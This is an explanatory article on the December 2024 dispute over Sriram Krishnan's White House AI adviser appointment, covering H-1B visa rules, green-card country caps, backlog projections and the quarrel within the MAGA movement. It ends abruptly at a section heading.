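# The skilled-immigration controversy over Sriram Krishnan's White House appointment

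## Who is Sriram Krishnan, and what job was he given?

On 22 December 2024, President-elect Donald Trump chose Sriram Krishnan, an Indian-born technology investor and American citizen, as senior White House policy adviser on artificial intelligence. Laura Loomer, a far-right activist and Trump ally, called the choice "deeply disturbing" on the social network X and attacked Krishnan's November post supporting more skilled immigration. According to New Lines Magazine's *Musk and MAGA Fight Over Visas*, the quarrel then grew into an open fight within Trump's "Make America Great Again" (MAGA) movement over the H-1B, a temporary visa for skilled workers, and over Indian immigrants as a group.

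### Krishnan's career

Krishnan comes from a middle-class family in Chennai, in southern India. In the late 1990s he persuaded his father to buy him a computer, and since the family could not afford dial-up internet, he learned to program from books at night. A blog post he wrote about Microsoft caught the attention of an executive there and led to a job in 2005, according to Rediff's *When Zoho CEO wanted to hire Trump's AI advisor* (2024). Fortune's *Why Elon Musk could make Sriram Krishnan next CEO of Twitter* (2022) gives 2007 as the year he started at Microsoft, but 2007 is also the year he moved to the United States, and the earlier date fits the visa he used. Axios' *What to know about Sriram Krishnan, whose AI appointment sparked MAGA outrage* reported that he came on an L-1, which is for transferring someone a company already employs abroad.

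He spent about six years at Microsoft in Seattle, mostly on Azure, its cloud computing service. In 2013 he went to Facebook, where he worked on Audience Network, a system for placing advertisements in mobile games and apps. In 2016 he became an American citizen and joined Snap, which was building its own advertising technology before going public. He also worked at Yahoo. His last product job was at Twitter, where he helped shape the home timeline, according to *Sriram Krishnan*, a short official-style biography from the Milken Institute.

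During the pandemic Krishnan and his wife, the entrepreneur Aarthi Ramamurthy, started a talk show on the audio app Clubhouse, with guests such as Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, a large investor in Clubhouse, made him a general partner around the start of 2021. The firm also helped finance Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022, and Krishnan represented it there after the takeover. He spent time in what Axios called the "war room" with David Sacks, another investor and a friend of Musk. Krishnan was close enough to Musk that Fortune discussed him as a possible chief executive of Twitter that November. Musk gave the job to someone else, and in 2023 Krishnan moved to London to open Andreessen Horowitz's first European office and invest in young cryptocurrency companies. In November 2024, before Trump had offered either him or Sacks a job, Krishnan announced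 that he would leave the firm at the end of the year.

Krishnan was not a political figure before the appointment. Axios described him as an "unlikely candidate for controversy", known in Silicon Valley mainly for being easy to get along with.

### The post as Trump announced it

Trump announced four technology appointments that Sunday on Truth Social, his own social network. Nextgov's *Trump announces more tech policy team members* (2024) listed Michael Kratsios as director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, Lynne Parker as executive director of the president's council of science advisers, Bo Hines as executive director of a council on digital assets, and Krishnan as senior policy adviser for artificial intelligence. Krishnan would work in Kratsios's office, which advises the president on science and technology. Krishnan did not need a Senate vote because he was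 a staff adviser, but Kratsios did, and MeriTalk's *Trump announces OSTP tech crypto policy appointments* reported that Trump planned to nominate him.

Northeast Herald's *US President-elect Donald Trump appoints Chennai-born entrepreneur Sriram Krishnan as AI advisor* has the fullest version of Trump's wording. Krishnan was to work closely with Sacks, focus on keeping the United States ahead in AI, and "help shape and coordinate A.I. policy across Government", partly through the council of science advisers. Sacks was the senior of the two. Trump had named him "White House A.I. & Crypto Czar" on 5 December and had also put him in charge of that council.

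This description does not mention immigration. The departments of Homeland Security, State and Labor run the visa system, and Congress sets the numerical limits that the critics cared about, so an AI adviser could argue for changing those limits but had no power to change them. Axios made the same point about the job but saw some possible overlap, because American AI companies need skilled staff and immigrants have founded many successful technology start-ups. That reading is fair, because the critics objected to what Krishnan might say to the president, and the job, which he held from January 2025 to the end of June 2026, gave him the opportunity to say it.

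### Two wings of one coalition

Trump won in 2024 with the help of two groups that wanted different things from his victory. The older group, the populist wing, has its roots in the 2016 campaign. It wants less immigration, including legal immigration, and distrusts large technology companies. Its main voices in this dispute were Loomer and Steve Bannon, who had helped run the 2016 campaign and called the skilled-worker visa system a "scam". The wing argues, in New Lines Magazine's summary, that Congress meant the H-1B visa for exceptional people, but technology companies use it to fill low and middle-ranking jobs for much less than Americans would ask.

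This wing had good reason to expect restriction, because Trump had restricted skilled visas in his first term. In fiscal year 2018, the government refused 24% of applications for new H-1B workers, according to Pew Research Center's *What we know about the U.S. H-1B visa program*. The figure was 6% in fiscal 2015, according to *The H-1B Visa Program and Its Impact on the U.S. Economy* (2025), a fact sheet from the American Immigration Council, which favours immigration. In 2020, during the pandemic, Trump also barred many foreign workers, including H-1B holders, from entering the country. President Joe Biden let the order lapse in March 2021.

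The tech wing consisted of investors and executives who joined Trump around the 2024 election. Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX and owns X, was the most prominent. Others were Sacks and the entrepreneur Vivek Ramaswamy, whom Trump had picked alongside Musk to lead a new cost-cutting body, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE). Krishnan belonged to this wing by career and friendship. Kratsios also belonged to some degree. He had been chief of staff to the investor Peter Thiel before Trump's first term, as Axios' *Trump names picks for key science and AI posts* (2024) noted.

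Trump's promises when he appointed Sacks make it fairly clear what these people hoped for. In *Statement by President-elect Donald J. Trump Announcing the Appointment of David O. Sacks*, Trump (2024) spoke of making the United States the global leader in AI and cryptocurrency, giving the crypto industry the legal clarity it had been asking for, and protecting free speech online from "Big Tech bias and censorship". The last promise could please both wings, since the populists had complained about social media moderation for years. The statement's main promises to the industry did not mention visas, yet Musk and Ramaswamy held that the country had a "permanent shortage of excellent engineering talent" and that competitors would hire the engineers America turned away.

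The 2024 Republican platform put "merit-based immigration" ahead of "chain migration", in which immigrants sponsor their relatives. Populists could read that as a promise of fewer immigrants, and investors as a promise of more engineers. Trump had not yet said which reading was right when he appointed Krishnan.

### Temporary visas and green cards

Much of the argument that followed confused temporary work visas with green cards. A green card gives its holder permanent residence, which means they can live in the United States indefinitely, work for almost anyone, and later apply for citizenship. A temporary work visa, such as the H-1B or L-1, admits a person for a set purpose and a limited time.

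Congress allows about 140,000 employment-based green cards a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Employment-Based Immigration Policy* (2024). Workers' spouses and children count towards that total, so the number of workers is well below 140,000. People born in any one country may ordinarily receive no more than 7% of these cards, a rule known as the country cap, which Krishnan had criticised.

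The law lets workers on temporary H-1B and L-1 visas seek a green card while they work. Most people who get an employment-based green card already live in the United States, often working for the company that sponsors them. But employers sponsor far more people than there are green cards, so many workers wait for years, especially those from India and China. Krishnan went from a temporary visa to permanent residence to citizenship in nine years.

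Krishnan started on an L-1, the simpler of the two temporary visas. A company uses it to bring an existing employee from a foreign office to an American one. L-1 visas have no annual limit or lottery, and the employer does not have to make the formal promise about wages that the H-1B requires. Critics of skilled immigration object to the L-1 as well, and Wilson (2022), in *Temporary Professional Foreign Workers*, wrote that policymakers' concerns had focused on the L-1 and the H-1B. In December 2024, though, nearly all the attention went to the H-1B.

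### How a worker got an H-1B in late 2024

The H-1B is for jobs that normally require at least a bachelor's degree in a particular field. The employer does almost everything, and a worker without a willing employer cannot apply. For most companies the process at the time of the dispute went like this:

1. In spring the employer registered online each person it wanted to hire. The fee was $10, due to rise to $215 for the next round.
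2. If employers had registered more people than there were places, U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), the agency that handles immigration applications, held a random draw. It first filled the 65,000 ordinary places and then 20,000 more for people with a master's degree or doctorate from an American university.
3. An employer whose candidate won had at least 90 days to file a full petition. With it went a statement, approved by the Department of Labor, promising to pay at least the prevailing wage, a minimum that depends on the occupation, the area and one of four skill levels.
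4. Once USCIS approved the petition, a worker abroad applied for the visa at an American consulate. Someone already in the country, typically a foreign student, applied to change status without leaving.
5. The approval lasted three years, and the employer could extend it to six. Workers whose employers were sponsoring them for a green card could stay longer.

The third step matters to the economic dispute because most H-1B employers do not have to show that they looked for an American first. They promise fair pay and working conditions, which Wilson described as a less rigorous test than the one for most employment-based green cards, where the employer must establish that no qualified American is available. Companies that depend heavily on H-1B workers do have to recruit in the United States.

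The lottery is an administrative procedure. The statute, printed in govinfo's *Title 8—Aliens and Nationality*, requires the government to issue visas in the order in which petitions arrive, which is impractical when employers seek places for hundreds of thousands of workers at once. The same text shows that Congress raised the basic limit to 115,000 in fiscal 1999 and to 195,000 for 2001 to 2003, then let it fall back to 65,000. Employers have reached the limit every year since, according to *H-1B Petitions and Denial Rates For FY 2025* (2025), a brief from the National Foundation for American Policy, which regards the low limit as the programme's main defect.

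For fiscal year 2025, which began in October 2024, employers entered about 442,000 people for 85,000 places. USCIS picked roughly 128,000 of them in two draws, exceeding the number of places because it expects some employers not to follow through. The Hoover Institution's *Who wins the H-1B lottery?*, which uses government records from the four previous lotteries, found that one registration in five led to an approved petition. In those lotteries, a person registered by several employers had several chances of being picked. USCIS began counting each person once in fiscal 2025, and eligible registrations fell by 38.6% from the year before, though the number of people registered hardly changed. From fiscal 2027, the draw also favours better-paid jobs.

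The limit of 85,000 covers only part of the programme. Universities, their affiliated nonprofits, and nonprofit or government research organisations are exempt and can hire all year round. Renewals do not count towards the limit either. Pew Research Center therefore found nearly 400,000 approvals in fiscal 2024, about 141,000 for new employment and 258,000 for renewals. Neither number measures how many H-1B workers live in the country, because an approval usually lasts three years; NFAP puts that total at about 700,000.

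### India's share

People born in India have received most H-1B approvals every year since 2010. Pew Research Center put their share at 73% in fiscal 2023, with China second at 12% and no other country reaching 2%. The Hoover Institution puts India's share lower, at 67%, and China's at 15%.

Both can be right because they measure different groups. Hoover counted only new workers who came through the lottery. Pew counted every approval, including renewals, and Indians probably renew more often than others because they wait longest for green cards and need the H-1B to stay in the meantime. On either count, an argument about the H-1B in general is largely about Indian workers.

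## What had Krishnan proposed on green cards, and what would it change?

The argument over Krishnan's views on green cards rested on two short posts on X. According to American Compass' *In which Vivek and Elon say the quiet part really loud*, a conservative critique of the tech wing, the first was a reply on 14 November 2024 to Musk, who had asked people to send DOGE examples of "wasteful" and "insanely dumb" spending. "Anything to remove country caps for green cards / unlock skilled immigration", Krishnan answered, "would be huge". American Kahani's *Trump Appoints Internet Entrepreneur Sriram Krishnan as Senior Policy Advisor* reproduces the post, which did not name a bill or a number. Krishnan's reply was an odd answer to Musk's question, because the country cap is not spending and only Congress can repeal it.

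His reason, given in the second post, was that "we need the best, regardless of where they happen to be born" (Fox Business, *Elon Musk shoots down 'wrong-headed economic thinking,' says there's 'infinite potential'*). He also called it a "bizarre quirk" that the cap depends on birthplace and not citizenship. He was right about how the rule works. Someone born in Mumbai who has been a Canadian citizen for thirty years ordinarily still waits in the Indian queue.

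### Did Krishnan want more H-1B visas?

American Kahani and India Weekly both described Krishnan as vocal about expanding the H-1B programme. An opinion article in DNA India said he wanted to remove the country cap on H-1B visas, but no such cap exists. Indians receive around 70% of H-1B approvals, which a country cap would prevent. None of the three quoted a post in which Krishnan asked for a larger programme.

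Axios reported that Krishnan "hasn't specifically commented on H-1B visas" and that social media claims to the contrary were incorrect. *Skilled immigration is good*, from the newsletter Slow Boring, also pointed out that the November post did not mention the H-1B. An X user who drafted a correction to run beneath a post on the subject had found no verified statement from Krishnan in favour of removing H-1B limits. The draft is preserved in Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note Rating* (2024). An unsigned note is weak evidence by itself, but this one is consistent with the other two sources.

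Axios's denial is slightly too broad. According to The Federal's *What’s the row over Trump’s AI adviser Sriram Krishnan’s immigration views?*, Krishnan had posted a list in December of policies "to encourage entrepreneurship in the US". The list included creating a special visa for people who found companies and letting H-1B holders start companies or move to the founder visa. The Federal paraphrased most of this post, and India Weekly described it similarly.

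If the paraphrase is accurate, Krishnan did talk about H-1B workers, specifically about what they may do once they are in the country. An engineer who leaves an employer to start a company does not use up an extra H-1B. A founder visa would be a new way to enter the country, though Krishnan apparently did not specify how many would be issued. The posts therefore support Axios's main point that Krishnan is not known to have asked for more H-1B visas. The claim that he had may have come from combining the founder post with the phrase "unlock skilled immigration".

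### How the country cap works

Congress set the yearly total of employment-based green cards at 140,000 in 1990. It is a fairly small part of the system, roughly 12% of all the green cards the government issued in fiscal 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Permanent Employment-Based Immigration and the Per-country Ceiling*. The law divides the total into five categories, and nearly all of the dispute concerns the first three:

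- EB-1, for people of extraordinary ability, outstanding professors and researchers, and some multinational executives.
- EB-2, for professionals with advanced degrees and people of exceptional ability.
- EB-3, for professionals with a bachelor's degree, skilled workers with at least two years' training, and a limited number of other workers.

The first three employment-based categories each receive 28.6% of the total, or 40,040 cards. The last two, one for religious workers and other special cases and one for investors, receive 9,940 each.

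The 7% country cap, in section 202(a) of the Immigration and Nationality Act, then applies within each category. It is an upper limit and reserves no green cards for any country. Iceland has the same ceiling as India, but if Icelanders do not apply, the cards go to other applicants.

That is how India can go above 7%. The Congressional Research Service's *The Employment-Based Immigration Backlog*, a report from March 2020, describes three ways in which spare cards move:

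1. Cards that one category does not use pass to another. EB-1 leftovers go to EB-2, and EB-2 leftovers to EB-3. Spare cards from the fourth and fifth categories go up to EB-1.
2. If a quarter of the year has more cards than applicants who can take them under the cap, the cap stops applying to the remainder. Congress added this rule in 2000.
3. Green cards that the family-sponsored categories leave unused in one year go to the employment categories in the next.

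Each of the three main categories has 40,040 green cards a year, so a strict 7% cap would give Indians about 2,803 in each, or roughly 8,400 in total. In fiscal 2019 they received 16,999, or about 14%. They received 9,008 cards in EB-1 and 5,083 in EB-3, where other countries had left many unused. In EB-2, where most Indians are waiting, they received 2,908, only about a hundred more than the strict cap, because applicants from other countries took nearly all the rest.

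### Who would wait less, and who longer

In the 2020 report, the Congressional Research Service counted 568,414 Indians in the EB-2 queue, including spouses and children. At 2,908 cards a year, the queue would take 195 years to clear, which is also the wait the Service gives for a new Indian applicant. China had 59,034 people waiting and an estimated wait of 18 years, while applicants from all other countries had no queue.

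If the country cap were removed and the annual total left unchanged, the 627,448 people in the queue would share 40,040 cards a year in order of filing date, and the last of them would wait about 16 years. A new Indian applicant's wait would fall from 195 years to roughly 16, and a Chinese applicant's would shorten slightly. A new applicant from Brazil or Germany, who faces no queue under the cap, would wait behind more than half a million people who had filed earlier.

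The same division with newer figures gives a similar result. The National Foundation for American Policy's *Employment-Based Immigration Backlogs and Waiting Times* (2026) estimated that 840,869 people were waiting in EB-2 in December 2025, of whom 731,566 were Indian. Without the cap, a new applicant from any country would wait about 21 years. The foundation puts the wait for an Indian who applies in 2026 at 179 years, which matches the Indian queue divided by the roughly 4,090 EB-2 cards a year that Indians received on average in fiscal years 2016 to 2018.

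The case for the proposal is weaker in EB-3. The 339,206 people waiting in that category would use about eight and a half years' supply of green cards. An Indian applicant's wait would fall from 38 years to about eight and a half, but the foundation estimates current waits of only 7 years for China and 6 for the Philippines. Applicants from those two countries would wait longer, even though the cap is supposed to hold them back.

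The 179-year wait is best read as a measure of how many people are in the queue for each available green card. Nobody will wait that long, since people give up, move to another country or die, but the backlog is still very bad. The National Foundation for American Policy estimates that in fiscal 2016 alone, the government approved EB-2 petitions covering 98,594 Indians, including family members, while 4,407 Indians received EB-2 green cards.

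### Projections to 2030

The division above leaves out the queue's yearly growth. The Congressional Research Service therefore projected the backlog to the start of fiscal 2030, both under existing law and under S. 386, a Senate bill that would have removed the cap. Both projections held new petitions at their 2018 level. That year the government approved enough petitions to cover about 262,000 workers and family members in the three categories, which together had 120,120 green cards.

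The estimated waits, in years, for someone whose petition has just been approved were as follows.

| Category and country of birth | Wait in 2020 | Wait in 2030, cap kept | Wait in 2030, cap removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EB-1, India | 8 | 18 | 7 |
| EB-1, China | 5 | 15 | 7 |
| EB-1, all others | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| EB-2, India | 195 | 436 | 37 |
| EB-2, China | 18 | 51 | 37 |
| EB-2, all others | 0 | 1 | 37 |
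| EB-3, India | 27 | 48 | 11 |
| EB-3, China | 5 | 17 | 11 |
| EB-3, Philippines | 2 | 2 | 11 |
| EB-3, all others | 0 | 5 | 11 |

The total backlog would grow from 915,497 people to 2,195,795 with or without the bill, because the bill would not have added any green cards. Removing the country caps would make waits equal across countries, but by 2030 a newly approved EB-2 applicant from any country would face a 37-year wait.

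So far the queue has grown more slowly than that. The National Foundation for American Policy put it at 1.26 million in December 2025 and expects it to pass 2 million by 2040, about a decade later than the earlier projection. The two organisations estimate family members differently, so their totals are not strictly comparable. The pandemic is one clear cause of the slower growth. Closed consulates and visa restrictions left many family-sponsored green cards unused, and these passed to the employment categories under the third rule above, adding about 280,000 cards between fiscal 2020 and 2024. The backlog still rose by about a fifth between April 2020 and December 2025.

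The foundation notes that the Trump administration's restrictions on family immigration in 2025 and 2026 could produce another such surplus. Indian engineers could then get green cards somewhat sooner, because fewer would go to family immigrants.

### The queue at the end of 2026

The State Department publishes a monthly visa bulletin with a cutoff date for each category and country. Applicants can get a green card only if their priority date is earlier than the cutoff. The priority date is usually the day the government received the employer's application for a labour certification, which confirms that no qualified American is available.

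The December 2026 cutoff dates for Indian applicants are 1 February 2023 in EB-1, 1 November 2013 in EB-2 and 22 January 2014 in EB-3, according to Business Today's *US Visa Bulletin December 2026* (2026). All three are unchanged from November. An Indian applicant who reaches the front of the EB-2 queue this month has therefore waited about thirteen years. Chinese applicants are nearly eight years ahead in both EB-2 and EB-3 (Business Today, *US Visa Bulletin*, 2026).

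By the end of May, the State Department had confirmed that India had also reached its fiscal 2026 limit for EB-2 green cards, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *US Department of State Releases June 2026 Visa Bulletin* (2026). The government would issue no more to Indians in that category until the new fiscal year began in October.

Most other countries now have a queue too. In August the National Foundation for American Policy wrote that EB-2 had no backlog for any country except China and India. NoticeWatch's *Visa Bulletin priority dates* (2026) shows a November cutoff of 1 April 2025 for most countries, a wait of about nineteen months. That weakens the contrast Krishnan's supporters drew in 2024 between a long Indian queue and none elsewhere, though nineteen months is still far shorter than India's thirteen years.

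### The bills to remove the cap

Since 2011, members of Congress had been trying to do what Krishnan wanted, mostly through versions of the Fairness for High-Skilled Immigrants Act. The 2019 version came closest to succeeding. Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat from California, introduced it in the House as H.R. 1044, and Mike Lee, a Republican from Utah, introduced S. 386 in the Senate. The House passed its bill on 10 July 2019 by 365 votes to 65, with many Republicans voting for it.

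Over the following months the Senate bill collected provisions for the people who stood to lose. As the Congressional Research Service described it in March 2020, S. 386 would have:

- Phased the cap out over three years, during which people from outside the two largest sending countries would keep 15% and then 10% of the EB-2 and EB-3 cards.
- Guaranteed that nobody with an already approved petition would wait longer because of the change.
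- Reserved up to 5.75% of EB-2 and EB-3 cards for applicants abroad, for nine years.
- Reserved up to 4,400 EB-3 cards a year for nurses and physical therapists, with more for their families, for six years.
- Raised the separate country cap on family-sponsored green cards from 7% to 15%.

Without these protections, removing the caps would mean issuing green cards in strict order of filing date. Indians who applied in 2014 or 2015 would come before a Chinese applicant from 2022 or a Nigerian one from 2025, and for some years Indians would receive almost every EB-2 card.

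The Senate passed an amended version in December 2020, but the two chambers did not reconcile their versions before that Congress ended. A successor, the EAGLE Act, was due for a House vote in December 2022, but the Democratic leadership withdrew it.

In 2022, the House tried to bypass the country cap by exempting some immigrants from the numerical limits on green cards. The exemption, which it approved as part of what became the CHIPS and Science Act, covered people with doctorates in science and technology and people with master's degrees in critical industries. Senator Charles Grassley, an Iowa Republican, blocked it in the negotiations over the final bill, according to the National Foundation for American Policy. Unlike the repeal bills, the exemption would have increased the number of green cards and shortened the queue as a whole. The country cap remains in force.

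### Loomer's reading and Sacks's reply

Loomer read Krishnan's post as a call for open-ended immigration and wrote that he wanted to "REMOVE all restrictions on green card caps" (quoted by Jayaraman in *President-elect Trump’s Tech Appointment Ignites Debate on Immigration, Culture, and Innovation*). Sacks replied that Krishnan wanted to remove only the country caps, still favoured skills-based criteria, and did not want an unlimited programme. Musk answered, "Makes sense".

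Sacks was right about Krishnan's wording. Krishnan had written "country caps", and those can be removed while the 140,000 limit stays, as every version of the House and Senate bills in 2019 and 2020 proposed. Loomer had treated a proposal about the order in which applicants receive green cards as one about how many are issued.

Sacks's explanation had its own problems. In the text The Federal quotes, he said that every country "gets allocated the same number of green cards", but the law sets a maximum for each country rather than allocating it a fixed number. He put the Indian wait at 11 years, which is roughly how long people then reaching the front had waited, and far less than a new EB-2 applicant could expect. He also said that Krishnan wanted the programme to be "entirely merit-based". Removing the cap would not achieve that, because applicants within each category would be served in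 order of filing date, so an ordinary programmer who applied in 2014 would come before a brilliant one who applied in 2024. Ranking applicants by merit would require a different law.

Sacks also addressed only the first half of Krishnan's sentence. Most readers would take the second half, "unlock skilled immigration", to mean more of it. Arvind Srinivas, chief executive of the AI company Perplexity, insisted that this kind of reform "doesn't mean more immigration", but he was giving his own view. A founder visa would presumably admit some people who cannot come now. Loomer was wrong about the cap, but she reasonably suspected that Krishnan wanted more skilled immigrants. He had not said how many more, and nothing he is known to have written supports the word "all".

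She also claimed that an H-1B engineer today is a "chain migration superspreader" tomorrow who brings in a hundred dependent relatives. The worker's spouse and minor children already count towards the 140,000, and in 2018 these relatives took 54% of the cards in the first three categories. Other relatives have to come later through the family system, which has its own limits and a waiting list of about 3.8 million people. Removing the employment cap would not raise those limits.

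### The case for keeping the cap

Supporters of repeal argue mainly that the current system is unfair. Because of where they were born, an engineer from Hyderabad can wait thirteen years for a green card while one from Warsaw, with the same degree and employer, waits nineteen months. During the longer wait, a child who turns 21 may lose legal status, and if the worker dies, the family loses its place in the queue. Supporters also say that some employers prefer Indian workers because the wait makes it hard for them to leave, and that American companies lose people to countries with quicker systems.

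Restrictionists can accept all of this and still defend the cap. They can point out that it does stop a few countries from taking most of a limited supply of green cards, and that repeal would move the wait from one group of immigrants to another. The Congressional Research Service's projection supports them. The same number of people would be waiting in 2030 with or without repeal, but repeal would lengthen the EB-2 wait for applicants from outside India and China from one year to 37 years.

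The same wait also burdens some applicants and employers more than others. A software engineer on an H-1B can usually keep working in the United States while waiting, but a nurse in Manila usually cannot, because there is no dedicated temporary visa for nurses. The hospital has to leave the post empty or find someone else. Repeal would therefore favour employers whose staff are already in the country on temporary visas, above all in information technology. Most H-1B workers are Indian, and 66% of H-1B petitions in fiscal 2018 were for computer-related jobs. S. 386 included protections for nurses and overseas applicants, which suggests that its drafters accepted this objection, but the protections were temporary.

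The supporters' argument about exploitation has a related weakness. If long waits give employers power over workers, repeal would spread that power across more nationalities without reducing the number of people under it. Indians would gain some freedom, while Brazilians and Poles would lose some.

Repeal could also affect hiring. Employers can offer Indian graduates the prospect of permanent residence, but that prospect is worth little now that the wait is many decades. If repeal cut the wait to twenty years or less, more Indians might accept the same job, perhaps for lower pay. Restrictionists expect employers to respond by recruiting even more heavily in India. But employers who want workers to stay might recruit less there, because those workers could leave sooner. The Congressional Research Service's projection doesn't show which is more likely, because it assumes the same number of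 new petitions with or without the cap. Since the ordinary H-1B limit is already full, any extra demand would mostly change who gets those visas rather than how many are issued, except at exempt employers such as universities.

Restrictionists would instead address the backlog by letting fewer people join it. Congress could, for instance, end the rule that lets H-1B and L-1 workers seek permanent residence while on a temporary visa. That would slow the growth of the queue but do some harm to the industries that depend on these workers. The nearly one million Indians already waiting would benefit only if fewer applicants from other countries meant more green cards were left over for them.

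## How did criticism of one appointment become a fight over H-1B visas?

Loomer started the argument about green cards on 23 December 2024, the day after Trump announced the appointment, and it lasted only two or three days. By Christmas Day she and Musk were arguing about H-1B visas, and on 26 December a post by Ramaswamy set Trump's supporters arguing about how Americans bring up their children. The underlying quarrel, about who had influence with Trump, outlasted the others. Most of this took place on X. The fullest day-by-day account from that week is *December 27, 2024* (Richardson, 2024), a newsletter by a historian who is hostile to both sides but quotes them at length.

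### Loomer's case against Krishnan

Krishnan's post about country caps was more than five weeks old when Loomer took it up. From the first day, she used him as an example in a wider objection to the tech wing's influence. She wrote that an alarming number of "career leftists" were getting jobs under Trump, as Jayaraman reported. She also wrote that jobs in technology "should be given to American STEM students". She complained that none of the technology executives then meeting Trump had supported him in 2020 or in the 2024 primaries, and she suspected many of them of wanting government posts to enrich themselves and win defence contracts.

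She then looked for evidence that he was disloyal. Soap Central's *What did Laura Loomer say?* reports that she asked Krishnan on X why he had given money to Kamala Harris's campaign less than a month before the election. But the donor was a different Sriram Krishnan, who worked at another venture capital firm. Sacks pointed this out and asked Loomer, "Have you told the President yet?" The other Krishnan joked that he should turn up at the White House on 20 January and claim a desk.

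Loomer had also posted Federal Election Commission donation records that contained personal details. She deleted them and apologised to Krishnan for "accidentally doxxing" him. She did not withdraw the accusation about Harris in the apology quoted in The Daily Beast's *Laura Loomer Apologizes After She ‘Doxxes’ Trump’s AI Guy*.

Loomer complained about another donation, and Krishnan had indeed given money to Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley. Khanna wrote that he was proud of the support and that he favoured reforming the H-1B system. He told Loomer that whether Krishnan kept his job would be "the test of your influence with the new President", and added, "My money is on him." In a post dated 25 December, which New India Abroad reproduced, Khanna called the critics "fools" and asked why they did not also object to Musk, who was born in South Africa, or to Jensen Huang,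 the Taiwanese-born head of the chipmaker Nvidia.

Khanna, a Democrat, meant to help, but he probably made things worse. He told one of Trump's most devoted supporters that she mattered less to Trump than a newcomer did, which was what she feared. According to Latin Times (2024), she replied that people like Khanna and Krishnan "want to replace our influence with Trump so we don't matter anymore". She asked whether the base should stay home at the 2026 elections.

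Sacks tried to narrow the dispute by writing that Krishnan would advise on AI and have no say over immigration. Sacks added that he "completely" trusted Stephen Miller, Trump's hard-line immigration adviser, to handle that subject. On Christmas Day, he signed off. Krishnan did not answer the attacks, so his critics and defenders argued over what he believed.

### From green cards to H-1B visas

Loomer was the first to shift the argument to H-1B visas. While arguing with Sacks, she wrote that she had "voted for a reduction in H-1B visas. Not an extension", although Krishnan is not known to have asked for an extension. The Week's *H-1B visa debate sparks MAGA infighting* reported that she also falsely claimed he wanted to remove all caps on H-1B visas. The mistake was easy to make, or to exploit, because most of the Indian engineers waiting for green cards hold H-1B visas. A complaint about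 the visa was also much easier to explain than one about per-country ceilings.

Musk then made the shift from Krishnan's appointment to H-1B visas permanent. On 25 December he told a critic on X that their understanding was "upside-down and backwards". He wrote that his companies would rather hire Americans because that was much easier than "the incredibly painful and slow work visa process", but that there was a "dire shortage" of talented and motivated engineers. In another post that day he called the shortage permanent and "the fundamental limiting factor in Silicon Valley". He compared the country to a sports team that has to recruit the best players from anywhere to win the championship. New India Abroad and NewsDrum embedded these posts with the date, so later accounts that place the first one on Christmas Eve, such as Roytburg's *Elon Musk once vowed to ‘go to war’ for H-1Bs* (2025),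 are a day early.

Musk's posts undermined Sacks's defence of Krishnan. Sacks had argued that Krishnan wanted a narrow change to the green-card queue and would have no power over immigration anyway. Musk argued that America needed more foreign engineers, which was what Loomer had accused Krishnan of wanting. After that, her followers had no reason to care what Krishnan had written, because Musk, the richest man in Trump's circle, had made the larger claim.

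Musk had also put his claim of an engineer shortage in a form that was easy to attack. Critics asked why companies so short of engineers had laid off so many technology workers in 2024. On 26 December Musk narrowed the claim to "the top ~0.1% of engineering talent" (Hetzner, 2024, *Trump's MAGA base is turning on Elon Musk*). A day earlier, by Richardson's account, he had suggested that the country needed twice as many engineers as it had. The narrower claim did not fit the H-1B well, because the visa admitted ordinary graduates by lottery. A programme for the top 0.1% would look more like the EB-1 green card.

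The replies from the right on 26 and 27 December were mostly about wages and power at work. Ann Coulter, the conservative columnist, wrote, "American workers can leave a company. Imported H-1B workers can't," and said the industry wanted "indentured servants". She exaggerated, since H-1B workers can move if another employer files a petition, but they do depend on having a sponsor. Mike Cernovich, a right-wing influencer, called for congressional hearings, and Matt Gaetz, a former Republican congressman from Florida, mocked the "tech bros" for trying to shape immigration policy. The critics disagreed on a remedy. Nicole Shanahan, who had been Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s running mate, called the programme "predatory" and wanted it overhauled into a stricter system like Singapore's. Loomer, who had begun by asking for fewer visas, was writing by Thursday that Trump had promised to remove the programme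 altogether.

### Ramaswamy's post on American culture

On 26 December, Ramaswamy tried to explain why technology companies so often hire "foreign-born & first-generation engineers" over other Americans. He blamed a culture that had "venerated mediocrity over excellence for way too long", since at least the 1990s, and rejected the idea that Americans were less intelligent. A country that celebrated "the prom queen over the math olympiad champ", he wrote, would not produce the best engineers. He criticised sitcoms such as *Boy Meets World* and *Saved by the Bell* for glorifying popular children and mocking studious ones. He wanted parents to favour more maths tutoring, weekend science competitions and books, and fewer sleepovers, cartoons and afternoons at the mall, and warned that China would otherwise win.

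Musk had come close to this the day before, when he wrote that too few people in America were both talented and motivated. But he had mainly praised foreigners, while Ramaswamy was criticising the families of the people who had just voted for Trump. Ramaswamy also dismissed the populist wing's legal remedy. The populists believed that companies hire foreign workers because they are cheaper and cannot easily leave, so changing the law would bring the jobs back. Ramaswamy argued that companies hire them because they have worked harder since childhood, and he told Americans to stop "wallowing in victimhood" and trying to wish or legislate different hiring practices into existence.

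The phrase "first-generation" moved the argument away from visas because it included people like Ramaswamy, who was born in Ohio to Indian parents. They are American citizens and need no visa. If employers also prefer them, the H-1B cannot fully explain that preference, and abolishing it would not change it. Page made a similar observation shortly afterwards, writing that the H-1B debate is usually about economics and that Ramaswamy had turned it to culture by arguing that the children of native-born Americans do not work hard enough.

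Ramaswamy's post drew objections from well outside Loomer's circle. "There is nothing wrong with American workers or American culture," wrote Nikki Haley, the former governor of South Carolina, who had run against Trump for the nomination and is the daughter of Indian immigrants. She said the country should invest in Americans, not foreign workers. Axios judged that the attacks on Krishnan had been only a "warmup" for the anger at the post. Ramaswamy's complaint was still remembered a year later, when Axios' *5 turning points that explain MAGA's civil war* (2025) listed the December quarrel first, under the heading of America's "mediocrity" culture.

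Ramaswamy was only partly a defender of the H-1B, though most reports described him as one. In September 2023, as a presidential candidate, he had called the programme "a form of indentured servitude" and promised to "gut" it, replacing the lottery with selection by merit. On the day of the culture post, Hetzner noted, he said he still stood by those words. He and Coulter had thus described the visa in nearly the same terms, but they disagreed about why employers wanted foreign engineers, and his post had made that the main question.

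### The break between Musk and the populists

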